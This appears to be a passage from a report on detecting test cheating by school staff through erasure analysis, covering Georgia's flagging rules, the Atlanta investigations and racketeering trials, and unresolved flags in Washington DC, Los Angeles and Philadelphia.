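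These methods all test one pupil at a time, but a teacher who cheats usually alters many sheets. An extension of the index to whole groups was slightly too cautious. Sinharay (2018), in *Detecting Fraudulent Erasures at an Aggregate Level*, proposed two modified versions that detected more cheating in simulations, with false-positive rates close to their targets. Peng and Sinharay (2021) developed a version that detected still more. Its mixed model addresses the weakness in Georgia's formula by allowing for similarities among pupils in the same group and giving less weight to results from small groups.

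The error rates in these studies come largely from simulations, where honest pupils erase in the ways the researchers programmed. Real classes will have habits that nobody thought to simulate. Retesting flagged classes alongside comparison classes, as Chicago did in 2002, would be a better test.

### Georgia's stricter rule

For the 2014–15 tests, Georgia raised its cutoff. The state's auditors had found that classes between three and four standard errors above the average were generally of no concern once they looked at the details. The old rule could also overlook an extreme class if it was the only one in its school, since a school with 5 percent or fewer of its classes flagged counted as clear. Under the new rule, the auditors reviewed a school if either of these was true in grades 3 to 8:

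- At least 5 percent of its classrooms were four or more standard errors above the state average.
- At least one classroom was seven or more above it.

In high-school courses, where pupils erase less, one classroom at five was enough.

The higher cutoff also offsets much of the error from treating pupils as independent. With 20 pupils and a correlation of 0.05 between them, a nominal cutoff of 4 is really about 2.9. An honest class has about a 1 in 500 chance of exceeding it, close to the rate the original cutoff of 3 was meant to give.

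The staff first followed up a flag with a "desktop audit", searching the records for an innocent explanation. They checked whether a few pupils accounted for most of the changes, how large the class was, who had given the test and whether the school had been flagged before. If more than half the pupils had no wrong-to-right changes, systematic tampering was less likely. The staff repeated the review a week later to see whether they reached the same conclusions.

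In the first year, the rule flagged 94 classrooms in grades 3 to 8, across 40 schools, according to the office's *Desktop Audit Results* (2016). Even under this stricter rule, the auditors cleared 21 of the schools, about half, because they could accept an explanation for the flags from a desk review alone. Of the 63 classrooms that remained, 21 were in a single middle school. The districts then had to explain the remaining flags, and the state planned to send monitors to those schools for the next exam.

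### What the counts miss

An erasure count can detect cheating only if someone erases an answer, so it misses staff who fill in blanks, teach from a stolen copy of the test or help pupils before they mark an answer. In Atlanta, Wilson and colleagues found that some teachers pointed to the right choice at a pupil's desk or changed their tone of voice when they read it aloud.

The rule can also miss modest tampering. In a typical fourth-grade class of 20, a teacher could correct one reading answer for every pupil and raise the average only from 0.99 to 1.99, just under the 2009 threshold. Under the later cutoff of four, the teacher could correct 29 answers without the class being flagged. That could be enough to get several pupils over a pass mark if the teacher chose them carefully.

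Many states didn't analyze erasures at all. *Most states don't routinely scrutinize test erasures*, a 2011 survey by Bello and Toppo, found that only 20 states and Washington, DC analyzed erasures on all the paper tests that federal law required. Some of the others said they had no cheating problem, but Mathers pointed out that this is hard to know without checking. Cost was another reason, although New Mexico expected to pay only about $70,000 on top of the $2 million it spent on testing each year.

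Four of the states that didn't examine erasures gave their tests online, which leaves no erasure marks. As Georgia also moved its tests online, its testing contractor began developing replacements for erasure analysis that use computer records. By 2016 the contractor was piloting analyses of answer changes, similar answers among pupils, and the time pupils spent on each question.

A computer log avoids smudges and faint marks, but an analyst still has to decide what counts as a change. *Detection of Aberrant Answer Changes via Kullback–Leibler Divergence*, a report from the organization that runs the law-school admission test, notes that a pupil at a computer may select many answers before settling on one. Suppose D is correct and a pupil clicks through A, B and C before choosing it. The pupil has changed a wrong answer to a right one if the analyst counts the earlier clicks as answers, but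 has changed nothing if the analyst ignores them.

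## Atlanta: from erasure counts to confessions and trials

An erasure count can show that someone probably changed pupils' answers, but not who did it. In Atlanta, a newspaper noticed improbable scores, and the state then counted erasures. Investigators used the counts to question staff, 82 of whom confessed. The evidence was much stronger at some schools than at others.

### The summer make-up exam of 2008

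Georgia fifth-graders who failed the spring math test could take a make-up exam after a few weeks of summer school. In 2008, schools could count the make-up scores toward their federal targets for the first time. That December, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported improbably steep gains at some schools. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement then picked six schools whose gains were at least 3.5 standard deviations above the state average. It had the University of Georgia scan those schools' answer sheets, along with those of 1,986 pupils at similar schools.

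The table combines the scan with pass rates from the Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive Audit Report for the SBOE* (2009), a presentation to the state school board. The last two columns show results for the same pupils on the make-up exam and on the next spring's sixth-grade test.

| School | Average math gain (points) | Wrong-to-right changes per pupil | Passed make-up exam | Passed next spring |
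|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherton | 75.7 | 15.19 | 100% | 41.4% |
| Burroughs-Molette | 57.2 | 7.04 | 85.7% | 33.3% |
| Fair Street | 53.8 | 0.52 | not given | not given |
| Adamsville | 48.4 | 1.77 | not given | not given |
| Parklane | 44.9 | 8.92 | 83.3% | 29.2% |
| Deerwood | 41.2 | 3.44 | 87.5% | 41.7% |
| State average or comparison pupils | 16.4 | 0.75 | not given | not given |

Fair Street had the third-largest gain of the six, but its pupils had changed fewer answers than the comparison pupils. It had also met its federal target in the spring, so it had less reason to cheat. The auditors cleared it. They also dropped Adamsville, where only five of 26 pupils had unusually many erasures, compared with all 32 at Atherton.

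The auditors then interviewed staff at the other four schools. Teachers there had watched small groups of pupils take the exam and said the pupils didn't seem to change many answers. This undercut the most natural innocent explanation, that the pupils had made the changes themselves, and suggested that someone else had made them afterward.

Summer school at Deerwood Academy, in Atlanta, also provided an accidental comparison group, because pupils from Deerwood and four other schools sat in the same classes. Deerwood's pupils made very large gains, while those from the other four schools gained about as much as the state average, even though good teaching should have helped them all.

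The low pass rates the next spring fit this account, but they are weaker evidence. The sixth-grade test covered different material, and the auditors gave no figures for the comparison pupils, who may also have struggled. The make-up exam could not replace a retest run by outsiders, because the schools gave it themselves and kept the answer sheets afterward.

The auditors concluded in July 2009 that someone had changed answers at all four schools, and the state board stopped counting the schools as having met their targets. In Glynn County, the school board's attorney agreed that an adult had changed answers at Burroughs-Molette but couldn't identify the person. Atlanta rejected the finding about Deerwood. Its superintendent, Beverly Hall, wrote that an outside investigator hired by the district had found no evidence of tampering, that nobody had confessed, and that the school had no motive.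 Hall also argued that the auditors had left out a pupil whose score fell. Including that pupil would put Deerwood 3.3 standard deviations above average, just below the cutoff for an audit.

The state replied that the gain was only a reason to investigate, and that the evidence of cheating was the erasures, the ordinary results of the other four schools and the pupils' poor scores the next year. Hall's correction may have been right, but it was relevant only to whether the auditors should have looked at Deerwood. A Deerwood educator later confessed to cheating.

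### From a few schools to the whole district

The newspaper next looked for odd results on the regular spring tests, using each school's average score in 2008 to predict how the next grade up would do in 2009. The formula allowed for regression to the mean, so a fifth-grade reading average of 850, for example, gave a prediction of 840 the next year. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Are drastic swings in CRCT scores valid?* (2009) reported 19 elementary schools with at least one result four or more standard deviations from the prediction. Twelve were in Atlanta, which had only 57 elementary schools.

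At West Manor Elementary, one group of fourth-graders ranked 830th in the state in math. A year later, as fifth-graders, they ranked first, although 60 percent of them had scored at the lowest level on the district's own practice exam two months before the test. The newspaper put the odds against such a gain at more than a billion to one. Like the odds quoted for erasures, that figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the practice results make a real gain of that size hard to believe.

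The analysis was weak mainly because the newspaper had only school averages and couldn't follow individual pupils. Atlanta officials said that families moving in and out could explain the jumps. The district had researchers at the University of Pennsylvania check this using its confidential records. According to *Report on Atlanta school cheating inquiry validates AJC analysis* (Torres, 2010), the researchers found that 14 of the newspaper's 22 odd results in Atlanta were still highly unusual after they accounted for turnover and demographics, and they found three more that the newspaper had missed. The district received the report in May 2010 but didn't publish it, and Hall kept saying that demographic shifts could explain some of the gains.

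By then the state had published its erasure analysis of the spring 2009 tests. Wilson and colleagues report that the analysis flagged more than a fifth of the classes in 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools (58 percent). In the rest of Georgia, it flagged that share of classes in only 54 of about 1,800 schools (3 percent).

One Atlanta class had an erasure count 53 standard errors above the average. If erasure counts in a class of 20 had a correlation of 0.10 between classmates, it would still be about 31 standard errors above. Many teachers were also flagged in reading, language arts and math, which pupils took on different days.

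These counts made it unlikely that Atlanta's strange scores came from good teaching alone, but they could not rule out every innocent explanation at individual schools. At one school, a math coach told investigators that he had taught pupils who were short of time to mark "b" or "c" and correct the answer later. Pupils who followed that advice would make honest wrong-to-right changes.

### The 2010 exam as an unplanned check

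If honest habits had caused the erasures, they should have continued the next spring. By then the 2009 counts were public, the governor had ordered the district to investigate, and the state had sent monitors to some of its schools. The flags mostly disappeared:

| School | Classes flagged in 2009 | Classes flagged in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks Middle | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Gideons Elementary | 88.4% | 25.0% |
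| Peyton Forest Elementary | 86.1% | 26.1% |
| F.L. Stanton Elementary | 83.3% | 7.1% |
| Cook Elementary | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| BEST Academy | 3.9% | 19.4% |

The same happened on a smaller scale across Georgia. The share of schools in the state's "severe concern" category fell from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, according to the Governor's Office of Student Achievement (*Office of Student Achievement Releases 2010 Spring CRCT Analysis Results*, 2011).

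Many principals told the investigators that the news coverage had made pupils afraid to erase. Most also said that teachers still encouraged pupils to erase when necessary, and none offered proof that pupils had erased less. Statewide fear couldn't explain the drop, because it would have lowered the state average that the rule compares each class with. Fear confined to Atlanta could explain some of the drop, but probably not a fall of 85 percentage points at Parks.

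The investigators found direct evidence that Cook's principal coordinated cheating in 2009. The district moved that principal to BEST in 2010, and flags rose fivefold there and nearly vanished at Cook. BEST had no state monitors because it had looked clean the year before. This is further suggestive evidence, but it comes from only one principal and two schools.

Scores fell too. *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes* (Sass, Apperson and Bueno, 2015), a study for the school district, found that pupils in flagged classes in 2009 had scored about half a standard deviation higher than pupils in classes at the investigated schools in 2010.

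All this is weaker evidence than retesting the same pupils a few weeks later would have given. The 2010 results came from a different exam, and each grade had a new group of pupils. Regression to the mean could also have lowered the most extreme counts. The monitors, the publicity and the threat of an investigation came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Erasures also don't measure what pupils know, and staff who had learned that the state was counting erasures could have switched to whispering answers.

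Whispering answers to pupils was probably already common in 2009. Sass and colleagues estimated how many answers pupils had right before any erasures. This number fell sharply in 2010 in first and second grade, where teachers read the questions aloud, but changed little in the higher grades, where pupils read the questions themselves. The pattern suggests that teachers had been giving young children the answers before the children marked them.

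### The district's inquiries

In February 2010, the state ordered 35 districts to investigate 191 schools, 58 of them in Atlanta. Atlanta named a "blue ribbon" commission, which hired consultants and reported in August. A majority of the city's school board at first refused to accept the report, and Governor Sonny Perdue judged it inadequate.

The commission's statistics were sound. Its consultants at Caveon, a test-security company, made their own index from the erasure data, and their 12 most suspicious schools were the same as the state's. One of the consultants later wrote in the newspaper that organized cheating had occurred at some Atlanta schools. But teachers of flagged classes had still not seen the figures for those classes when the state's investigators came to question them.

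The district had also failed to act on earlier warnings. In 2006, an investigator concluded that staff at Parks had cheated on a writing test. Hall and other senior officials knew of that finding, according to Wilson and colleagues, but took no action against the principal. That same year, the share of Parks eighth-graders who passed the state math test rose from 24 to 86 percent, and the district presented the school as a success. The first person to report cheating to the state's investigators had already told the district, which cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him.

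### How investigators used the counts

Perdue appointed special investigators in August 2010. Working with agents of the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, they conducted more than 2,100 interviews and reviewed over 800,000 documents. They used the erasure counts to decide which schools and teachers to question first, then showed staff the figures and asked for an explanation. They also checked the counts for individual pupils, and became more suspicious if many pupils in a class had a lot of erasures and 70 to 100 percent of those changed a wrong answer to a right one.

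At one school, a first-grade teacher suggested that her high erasure count came from her pupils reading her body language. In a second interview, she admitted lying in the first and said she had reworded some questions. She still denied pointing to answers. Two adults who had helped supervise her exams described her giving or signaling answers, and the investigators concluded that she had cheated.

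Parks is the clearest example of what testimony could add to the erasure counts. Seven teachers confessed. One of them said that he had opened the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, copied the tests for other teachers and melted the wrapping shut with a lighter. After the exam, a group of teachers changed answers in the room where the school kept the tests. The testing coordinator would not have allowed this, so the principal found ways to get him out of the building, including a retirement lunch. The teacher who had opened the booklets photographed the coordinator's office beforehand so that he could put everything back. The erasure counts had shown only that something was very wrong at Parks in 2009, but the confessions identified the people and the method, and dated the cheating back to 2006.

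In June 2011, the investigators reported finding cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 had confessed.

The evidence against the other 96 people named is more varied. At some schools, several witnesses described the same person cheating. At eight schools, the investigators named only the principal, and nobody confessed. In some cases they held principals responsible for failing to supervise the exam rather than for changing answers. Six principals refused to answer any questions, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. The investigators treated this refusal as an implied admission, which is allowed in a licensing case but not in a criminal trial.

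The school-by-school results suggest how heavily the erasure counts weighed when nobody confessed:

| Share of classes flagged in 2009 | Schools examined | Schools with a confession | Schools with no confession where investigators still found cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40% | 30 | 16 | 14 of 14 |
| Less than 40% | 26 | 14 | 0 of 12 |

Someone confessed at just over half the schools in each group. At the schools without confessions, the investigators found cheating at every heavily flagged school and at none of the others. They often had testimony in addition to the erasure counts. At Peyton Forest, for example, the investigators named ten people although nobody confessed. Still, the 44 findings are not fully independent confirmation that the counts were right. The confessions at 30 schools are better evidence, although people may have found it harder to deny cheating once they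 had seen the counts.

The investigators did not clear all of the other 12 schools either. At C.W. Hill Elementary, 15 classes had flags, one of them 25 standard errors above the average, but the school had closed and the investigators interviewed only one person. They wrote that they had "concerns" about several other schools but not enough evidence to go further. Crim High School was in the state's "severe concern" category because its only eighth-grade class had a flag on one of three tests. The investigators did conclude that nobody had cheated at Morris Brandon Elementary, where the one teacher with a flag had been on maternity leave during the exam.

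### The racketeering case

Perdue had told the investigators that teachers who testified honestly should not face criminal charges. In 2013, a grand jury indicted 35 educators, including Hall, on charges that included racketeering and making false statements. Racketeering laws, best known from organized-crime cases, allowed prosecutors to treat the cheating as one criminal enterprise and to charge supervisors who had not altered answer sheets themselves.

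Twenty-one of the 35 pleaded guilty and two died before trial, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One of the two was Hall, who died of breast cancer in March 2015. The remaining 12 stood trial for about seven months. On April 1, 2015, the jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering and acquitted the twelfth, a teacher, of all charges.

Judge Jerry Baxter sentenced three regional administrators to seven years in prison, which he later cut to three. Most of the others received one or two years. The Los Angeles Times' *8 Atlanta educators sentenced to prison in school cheating scandal* (2015) reports that the prosecutor, Paul Howard, had qualms about the sentences and said the aim had never been to put educators in jail.

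Two of the 11, an administrator and a fourth-grade teacher, went to prison in 2018 after the US Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. An appeal by Dana Evans, a former principal, raised a problem for any inquiry that relies on interviews, because answers that public employees must give to keep their jobs generally can't be used against them in a criminal trial. Prosecutors replied that Evans would have had a right to a hearing before losing her job, and that the Constitution doesn't protect lying. The appeals court upheld her conviction, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

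Six other defendants spent years waiting while their shared public defender argued that he couldn't fairly represent all of them. The last five settled more than ten years after the indictment. They waived their appeals, accepted that the evidence had been enough for the jury to convict, and apologized in court to the children of Atlanta. In return, they avoided prison, but they remained on probation and their convictions stand.

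The apologies add little to the evidence, because the defendants made them to stay out of prison. Baxter called some of them "a little squishy". One former teacher apologized for "any testing irregularities" on her pupils' exams, and two regional administrators said they had failed to prevent cheating by others, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*.

### Objections to the prosecutions

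Eight of the convicted educators had turned down lighter sentences and insisted they were innocent. Education Week (2015) reported that most of their lawyers said the offers required the educators to admit guilt and give up their right to appeal. An innocent person might refuse such an offer, but so might a guilty person who hoped to win on appeal.

Witnesses also had reasons to say what investigators wanted to hear. Honest testimony was supposed to protect teachers from prosecution, and a plea deal could keep a defendant out of prison. These incentives cast more doubt on accusations against colleagues than on confessions, since confessing could still end a teacher's career. About 150 educators resigned, retired or lost their appeals to keep their jobs.

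Critics also thought the punishment was unequal and too harsh. All 11 convicted educators were African American and worked in low-income schools. State investigators found similar misconduct in at least one other Georgia district, but authorities there chose not to bring criminal charges, according to Education Week's *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (2017). Supporters pointed out that the defendants had already lost their teaching certificates and pensions, and in some cases their homes.

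Baxter and Howard defended the case by pointing to the harm to children. Baxter said the cheating was "not a victimless crime" and that the schools had passed along pupils who later ended up in jail. That may have happened, but it is hard to show that false scores were the reason they ended up there.

### Effects on pupils

To measure the harm, Sass and colleagues estimated how many of the 11,553 pupils in flagged classes at the investigated schools in 2009 had altered answer sheets. As a baseline, they used the 2013 exam, when cheating seemed to have stopped. They counted pupils as affected if they had more wrong-to-right changes in 2009 than 95 percent of pupils had in 2013 (more than four in reading or language arts, or more than five in math). By this measure, 7,064 pupils probably had altered answers in at least one subject. The figure includes some pupils who made many corrections themselves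 and omits those whose teachers only whispered the answers.

Staff had mostly changed the answers of weaker pupils, who would probably have done worse in later years anyway, so the researchers compared affected pupils with others who had similar backgrounds and scores in 2010, the first year with mostly honest results. Between 2011 and 2014, the affected pupils scored about 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations lower in reading and 0.06 to 0.12 lower in language arts. That is roughly a quarter to half of what a middle-school pupil normally learns in a year.

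In math, pupils who had been in first or second grade in 2009 scored 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations lower, but older pupils showed no clear effect. Attendance fell by about one day a year at most, and behavior hardly changed.

False scores could hurt a pupil in several ways. The special investigators reported that some children missed out on special education because their scores were too high. Teachers who could correct the answers afterward also had less reason to teach well.

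But the estimates may be too large, because a single test score is a noisy measure of ability and matching pupils on their 2010 scores would not completely remove the difference between weaker and stronger ones. The largest estimated losses come from comparing pupils within the same class, where a teacher's choice of weaker pupils would distort the results most. The estimates could also be too small, because any learning lost before the 2010 exam would already have lowered the scores used for matching.

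Black children made up about three-quarters of the district's pupils but 98 percent of those with ten or more wrong-to-right changes, according to Atlanta Public Schools' *CRCT Erasure Analysis and Ongoing Remediation Update*. The district put 5,423 low-scoring pupils through a 12-week recovery program after the 2010 exam, but it chose them by their new scores, not by whether anyone had altered their old ones. When the 2014–15 school year began, the district still had no list of the affected pupils, and many of them had left.

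## Washington, DC, and other places where flags were never resolved

Investigators in Atlanta got confessions by taking the erasure counts to school staff and demanding explanations. Washington, DC also had striking erasure counts, and officials there ordered several reviews. None established whether adults had changed answers across the city, mainly because each review had a narrower scope.

### The flags and the rise of Noyes

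Gillum and Bello of USA Today obtained the erasure data under the city's freedom-of-information law. In March 2011, they reported that 103 public schools, more than half the total, had erasure rates above the city average at least once since 2008. Taken literally, this is weak evidence of cheating, since many honest schools will be above average in any given year.

The flags from CTB/McGraw-Hill, the company that scored the tests, are better evidence. It flagged a class only if its average number of wrong-to-right erasures per pupil was at least four standard deviations above the city average. In 2008, it flagged classes at 96 schools. The newspaper put the odds of a chance flag at 1 in 30,000, which assumes that classmates erase independently. If the rule worked like Georgia's and classmates' counts had a correlation of 0.10, an honest class of 20 would exceed the cutoff about once in 100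 tests. If the city had 2,500 class results, for example, there would be about 25 flags by chance, far too few to account for flags at 96 schools.

Noyes Education Campus became the best-known case. Its pupils' reading results rose steeply for three years, then fell:

| Spring | Pupils proficient in reading | Classrooms flagged for erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 24% | not given |
| 2007 | 44% | not given |
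| 2008 | 62% | 6 of 8 |
| 2009 | 84% | 80% |
| 2010 | 61% | 80% |

In 2009, pupils in one seventh-grade class at Noyes averaged 12.7 wrong-to-right erasures on the reading test, while the city average was below one. The federal government named Noyes a National Blue Ribbon School that year. Michelle Rhee, who ran the district from 2007 to 2010, tied pay and jobs to test scores. She twice gave Noyes teachers bonuses of $8,000 each and the principal $10,000.

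The 2010 decline at Noyes is suspicious but hard to interpret. Reading scores there fell 23 points, compared with an average of 4 points at the city's elementary schools. But the scanners still flagged 80 percent of Noyes classrooms that year, so the drop wasn't caused by an end to the erasures. One staff member blamed an influx of pupils from a closing school, many of whom had unidentified special needs.

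Eight of the ten schools where Rhee gave bonuses for gains in 2007 and 2008 were among the 96 with flags. About half of all schools had flags, so this is weaker evidence of cheating than it may seem. But three of the ten had flags in at least 85 percent of their classrooms, which is harder to explain.

### The investigation that didn't happen

In November 2008, Deborah Gist, who ran the city's equivalent of a state education department, recommended that the district and several charter schools investigate their erasures. Seven charter schools did, but the district spent five months questioning the statistics, partly because Gist's office had sent two lists of schools based on different methods. Gist left in April 2009, and her successor dropped the request.

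An official from Gist's office later told federal investigators that the district had appeared to be stalling, according to interview notes released with Anderson (2013), *Closing Memorandum for File 11-000491*, the federal inspector general's summary of the case. A district official said the lists kept changing and the district had no method for conducting such an investigation. The district could reasonably ask how the company had chosen the schools, but Noyes was on both lists, so the district could have started there while it argued about the others.

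### The district's hired reviewers

After the 2009 tests, McGraw-Hill flagged classes at 46 of the district's schools. Gist's former office chose eight of them for investigation, and the district hired Caveon, the test-security company that later worked for Atlanta's commission. Caveon's staff interviewed teachers and asked how schools had trained staff and stored the test booklets. John Fremer, the president of Caveon's consulting arm, told Gillum and Bello that "we didn't ask if teachers cheated." A district official sat in on every teacher interview, and sometimes the principal did too.

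The district did not ask Caveon to analyze the answers. Fremer said it would have helped to check whether individual pupils had got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Teachers offered innocent explanations for the erasures, such as having told pupils to review their work or to put an X beside choices they had ruled out. A scanner could count those X's as erasures if pupils made them on the answer sheet.

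The district cleared seven of the eight schools. At the eighth, Burrville Elementary, it concluded that a teacher had improperly cleaned up stray marks, and the class's scores were thrown out. Stanton Elementary was cleared, but one of its teachers could no longer give tests. Sanchez (2013) reported in *Long-Lost Memo Stirs Allegation Of Cheating In D.C. Schools* that Fremer later said Caveon had conducted an audit, not a thorough investigation of the erasures.

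Caveon also reviewed the 2010 tests. The firm Alvarez and Marsal reviewed the 2011 tests, clearing 58 of 60 classrooms and confirming cheating in two, according to DC Public Schools' *Independent Test Security Investigators Release 2011 DC CAS Report* (2012). None of these reviews covered 2008, the year with the most flags.

### The city inspector general

Kaya Henderson, Rhee's successor, asked the city's inspector general to investigate after the USA Today story. The office investigated for 17 months but looked in depth only at Noyes, for the school years 2008–09 to 2010–11. Its agents interviewed staff and surveyed parents by telephone. The teachers' unions complained that the agents had not interviewed pupils, according to the Washington Examiner's *Unions*.

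*Testimony of Charles J. Willoughby, Inspector General* (2013) reports that one teacher appeared to have helped pupils identify wrong answers during the exam. It also describes anecdotal evidence that teachers had received the real test booklets early and used them to write practice questions. But investigators could not corroborate the claim that staff had erased answers.

Staff had the opportunity to change answers. Noyes kept the answer sheets overnight in an office, and at least three people had keys to it. Pupils got the same sheets back each morning with their earlier answers on them, so they could also have made some of the changes. The Washington Examiner's *Inspector general confirms cheating at D.C. elementary school* reported that monitors said the former principal had barred them from classrooms during testing, which he denied.

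Willoughby gave several reasons for not extending the inquiry to other schools: high erasure counts weren't enough to conclude that anyone had cheated, Caveon had found no corroborated cheating, and Noyes staff who had worked elsewhere had not reported any. The first is a good reason not to punish anybody but a poor reason not to investigate. The second relies too heavily on Caveon's review, because Caveon had not asked teachers whether they cheated.

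### The federal review

The federal inspector general was helping the city's investigators when a lawsuit gave it a separate case to investigate. Adell Cothorne, who became principal of Noyes in August 2010, sued in May 2011 under a law that lets people report false claims for federal money. She alleged that the district had knowingly used inflated scores to win grants and awards.

Cothorne said she had found three employees in an office with erasers and pupils' completed practice tests, and that one joked about having to erase a spider a child had drawn. Breslow (2013) explains in *Education Department Finds No Evidence Of Widespread Cheating On D.C. Exams* that the incidents she described all involved a practice test, not the official exam. The district said it had no record that she had reported any tampering, while her lawyers said she had documents to prove that she had.

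The federal file draws on interviews with 48 people, including Noyes teachers and custodians, district officials, staff from a few other schools and someone from McGraw-Hill. Agents also examined Caveon's documents and subpoenaed records from a consulting firm that had advised the district on the 2008 erasures. Because the lawsuit was under seal, they couldn't tell the city's investigators about it until May 2012. According to Anderson, the city had finished its investigation by then.

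Some of the testimony was more specific than the conclusions suggest. One Noyes teacher had asked pupils to mark their practice-test answers in the booklet as well as on the answer sheet, and kept the booklets. When results came back, two or three pupils had more right answers on the answer sheet than in the booklet. Another teacher said he had seen the same thing in his class. This is close to direct evidence of tampering, but it concerns a handful of pupils on a test that didn't count.

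Anderson concludes in the memo that the investigation did not substantiate the alleged false claims or confirm widespread cheating. The only confirmed case on the official exam involved a Noyes teacher who admitted improperly helping pupils and lost their job. The city would probably have been entitled to the federal money whatever its scores, which undermined the lawsuit but did not show whether staff had changed answers. Anderson also acknowledges that investigators could no longer determine the true scores.

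### The memo published in 2013

In January 2009, Sandy Sanford, a consultant to the district, warned in a confidential memo that nearly 200 teachers at 70 schools might have changed pupils' answers in 2008, as Maxwell (2013) reported in *Secret Memo Suggests Cheating Likely Widespread in D.C. Under Rhee*. Sanford singled out Aiton Elementary, where staff had received bonuses for very large gains. The television journalist John Merrow published the memo in April 2013.

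The four-page memo was based on the testing company's erasure analysis, not on an investigation of any school, so it adds little to the evidence that anyone cheated. It matters because a consultant warned the district early, while the pupils could still be retested, that the problem might be serious.

Rhee said she hadn't seen the memo at the time and that it described "something that we already broadly knew", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Education advocate Michelle Rhee fends off accusations*. Henderson said she first learned of it in January 2013. Merrow said an unnamed source had been in meetings in 2009 where both women discussed the memo.

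### Six investigations

Henderson's main defense was that six investigations had found no evidence of widespread cheating. In 2012 she said of the city's report that "our gains and our losses are real" (DC Public Schools, *Chancellor Henderson Releases Inspector General's Report on Testing Integrity in 2010*). Her side could also cite McGraw-Hill's warning to officials not to infer cheating from the erasure data alone. A senior district official told investigators that Washington, unlike Atlanta, had received no anonymous tips, and that somebody would have talked in such a gossipy city.

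Critics replied that the investigations had been too narrow to find much. Merrow pointed to the 17 months spent on one school. McGraw-Hill had urged caution, but it wrote in the same document that the data could identify possible cheating for follow-up. A group of Noyes parents had also complained to the school board years before the flags. One of them, Marvin Tucker, had a daughter who scored as proficient in third-grade math in 2003 while still struggling to add and subtract. Her scores fell when she moved to another school.

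The critics have the stronger argument. The six investigations were not independent, since Willoughby relied partly on Caveon, and the city and federal agents shared many of their interviews. By April 2013, according to the Los Angeles Times, nobody had done an in-depth erasure analysis of the 2008 answer sheets. The investigations therefore gave little reason to rule out widespread cheating, though their flaws don't show that it happened.

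### What could have settled the question

A prompt retest would have been the most useful step. The scanners that scored the exams recorded erasures, so the company could in principle have flagged classes within weeks. The district could then have sent outsiders to retest those classes and comparison classrooms, as Chicago did. The results would have shown whether the original scores were inflated, though not who was responsible.

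A retest would still have been informative in November 2008, when Gist asked for an investigation. The pupils had had a summer break and a new teacher since taking the exam in April, but so had the comparison pupils. The longer a district waits, the more the two groups' experiences diverge, and the harder it is to attribute a gap between their scores to cheating on the original exam. Noyes's fourth-graders of 2008, 84 percent of whom had scored as proficient in math, would normally have finished eighth grade by the time the city's report appeared in August 2012.

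A child's knowledge changes from month to month, but answer sheets and computer files last, so an analyst could have checked years later whether the corrected answers were to questions implausibly hard for the pupils who supposedly answered them. Investigators could also have interviewed teachers without their employers present, asked them directly about cheating and talked to pupils, although memories fade too.

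Unresolved flags can hurt honest staff. A former teacher at Davis Elementary told city investigators that many of his pupils had arrived in 2010 with proficient scores but were struggling, and that two read at a first-grade level. The district fired him at the end of the year because of his pupils' low scores. The scanners had flagged a previous teacher's class for erasures, but the fired teacher had no proof that the earlier scores were false. A retest of the flagged class could have shown whether it was fair to judge him against those scores.

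### Washington's flags in 2014

By 2014, the city no longer relied on erasures alone. OSSE, the office that Gist had once led, used five kinds of flag for each group of pupils who took the test together:

| Flag | What set it off |
|---|---|
| Erasures | Many more wrong-to-right changes than the city average |
| Growth | Progress since 2013 at least four standard deviations above average |
| Drop | A decline since 2013 at least four standard deviations beyond the average |
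| Question type | A large gap between results on multiple-choice and written questions |
| Unlikely answers | Answer patterns at least four standard deviations more unusual than average for pupils of that ability |

Two flags, or erasure flags in the same subject two years in a row, led to an investigation. Missing test materials could also lead to one, and a 2013 law required the office to investigate some groups chosen at random.

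The question-type flag works because filling in a bubble is easier than forging a child's written answer. The drop flag may catch cheating from the year before, but it can also cast suspicion on an honest teacher whose students arrived with inflated scores.

In one case, investigators looked at the answer booklets and found that most of the "erasures" were marks pupils had made while ruling out choices, so the erasure flag was largely a false alarm. Teachers had given Caveon the same innocent explanation years earlier, and checking it required only looking at the booklets. But the flag still led investigators to a real violation. Two of the three pupils interviewed said the teacher had pointed them back to particular questions, and the teacher admitted telling pupils to check answers that were wrong.

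Other cases still ended without a clear answer. At Cardozo, where 15 test booklets were missing, OSSE's investigators could reach only one of the adults who had helped supervise the exam. One teacher refused to be interviewed unless the conversation was recorded. A pupil initially confused the exam with a different one, and the school couldn't prove it had returned the booklets.

### Los Angeles: altered answers but no names

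Los Angeles officials had got further than Washington's by establishing that adults had changed answers. They identified 25 classes at 18 schools with suspicious erasures on a 1985–86 state test. The Los Angeles Times' *Schools Can't Pin Down Blame for Cheating on Test* reports that 106 of 107 changed answers at Colfax Avenue Elementary went from wrong to right, as did 128 of 138 in two classes at Lanai Road Elementary. Paul Possemato, who led the inquiry, first said the district had identified 25 teachers and an aide. A week later he said the district could not tell "who had the eraser in their hand."

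Too many people had handled the tests. Thirteen of the 18 schools had stored them in unlocked areas, and some teachers had kept them for up to a week after the exam. Staff also routinely "cleaned up" the answer sheets. The Los Angeles Times' *Education Board Informed of Lax Test Procedures* reports that the district didn't begin interviewing school staff until April 1987, during the next school year, and that officials believed the law barred them from asking teachers directly whether they had tampered with scores. Some school board members concluded that the district should stop looking for the culprits and concentrate on later tests.

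### Philadelphia: an audit nobody acted on

A statistical audit of Pennsylvania's 2009 tests flagged schools in 38 districts, including Philadelphia. It was not released until 2011, when journalists reported on it and the state began to investigate in earnest. By then the pupils had taken two more rounds of exams. Herold and Mezzacappa report in *New evidence* that analyses of the 2010 and 2011 tests also found suspicious erasures, and 53 Philadelphia schools came under suspicion.

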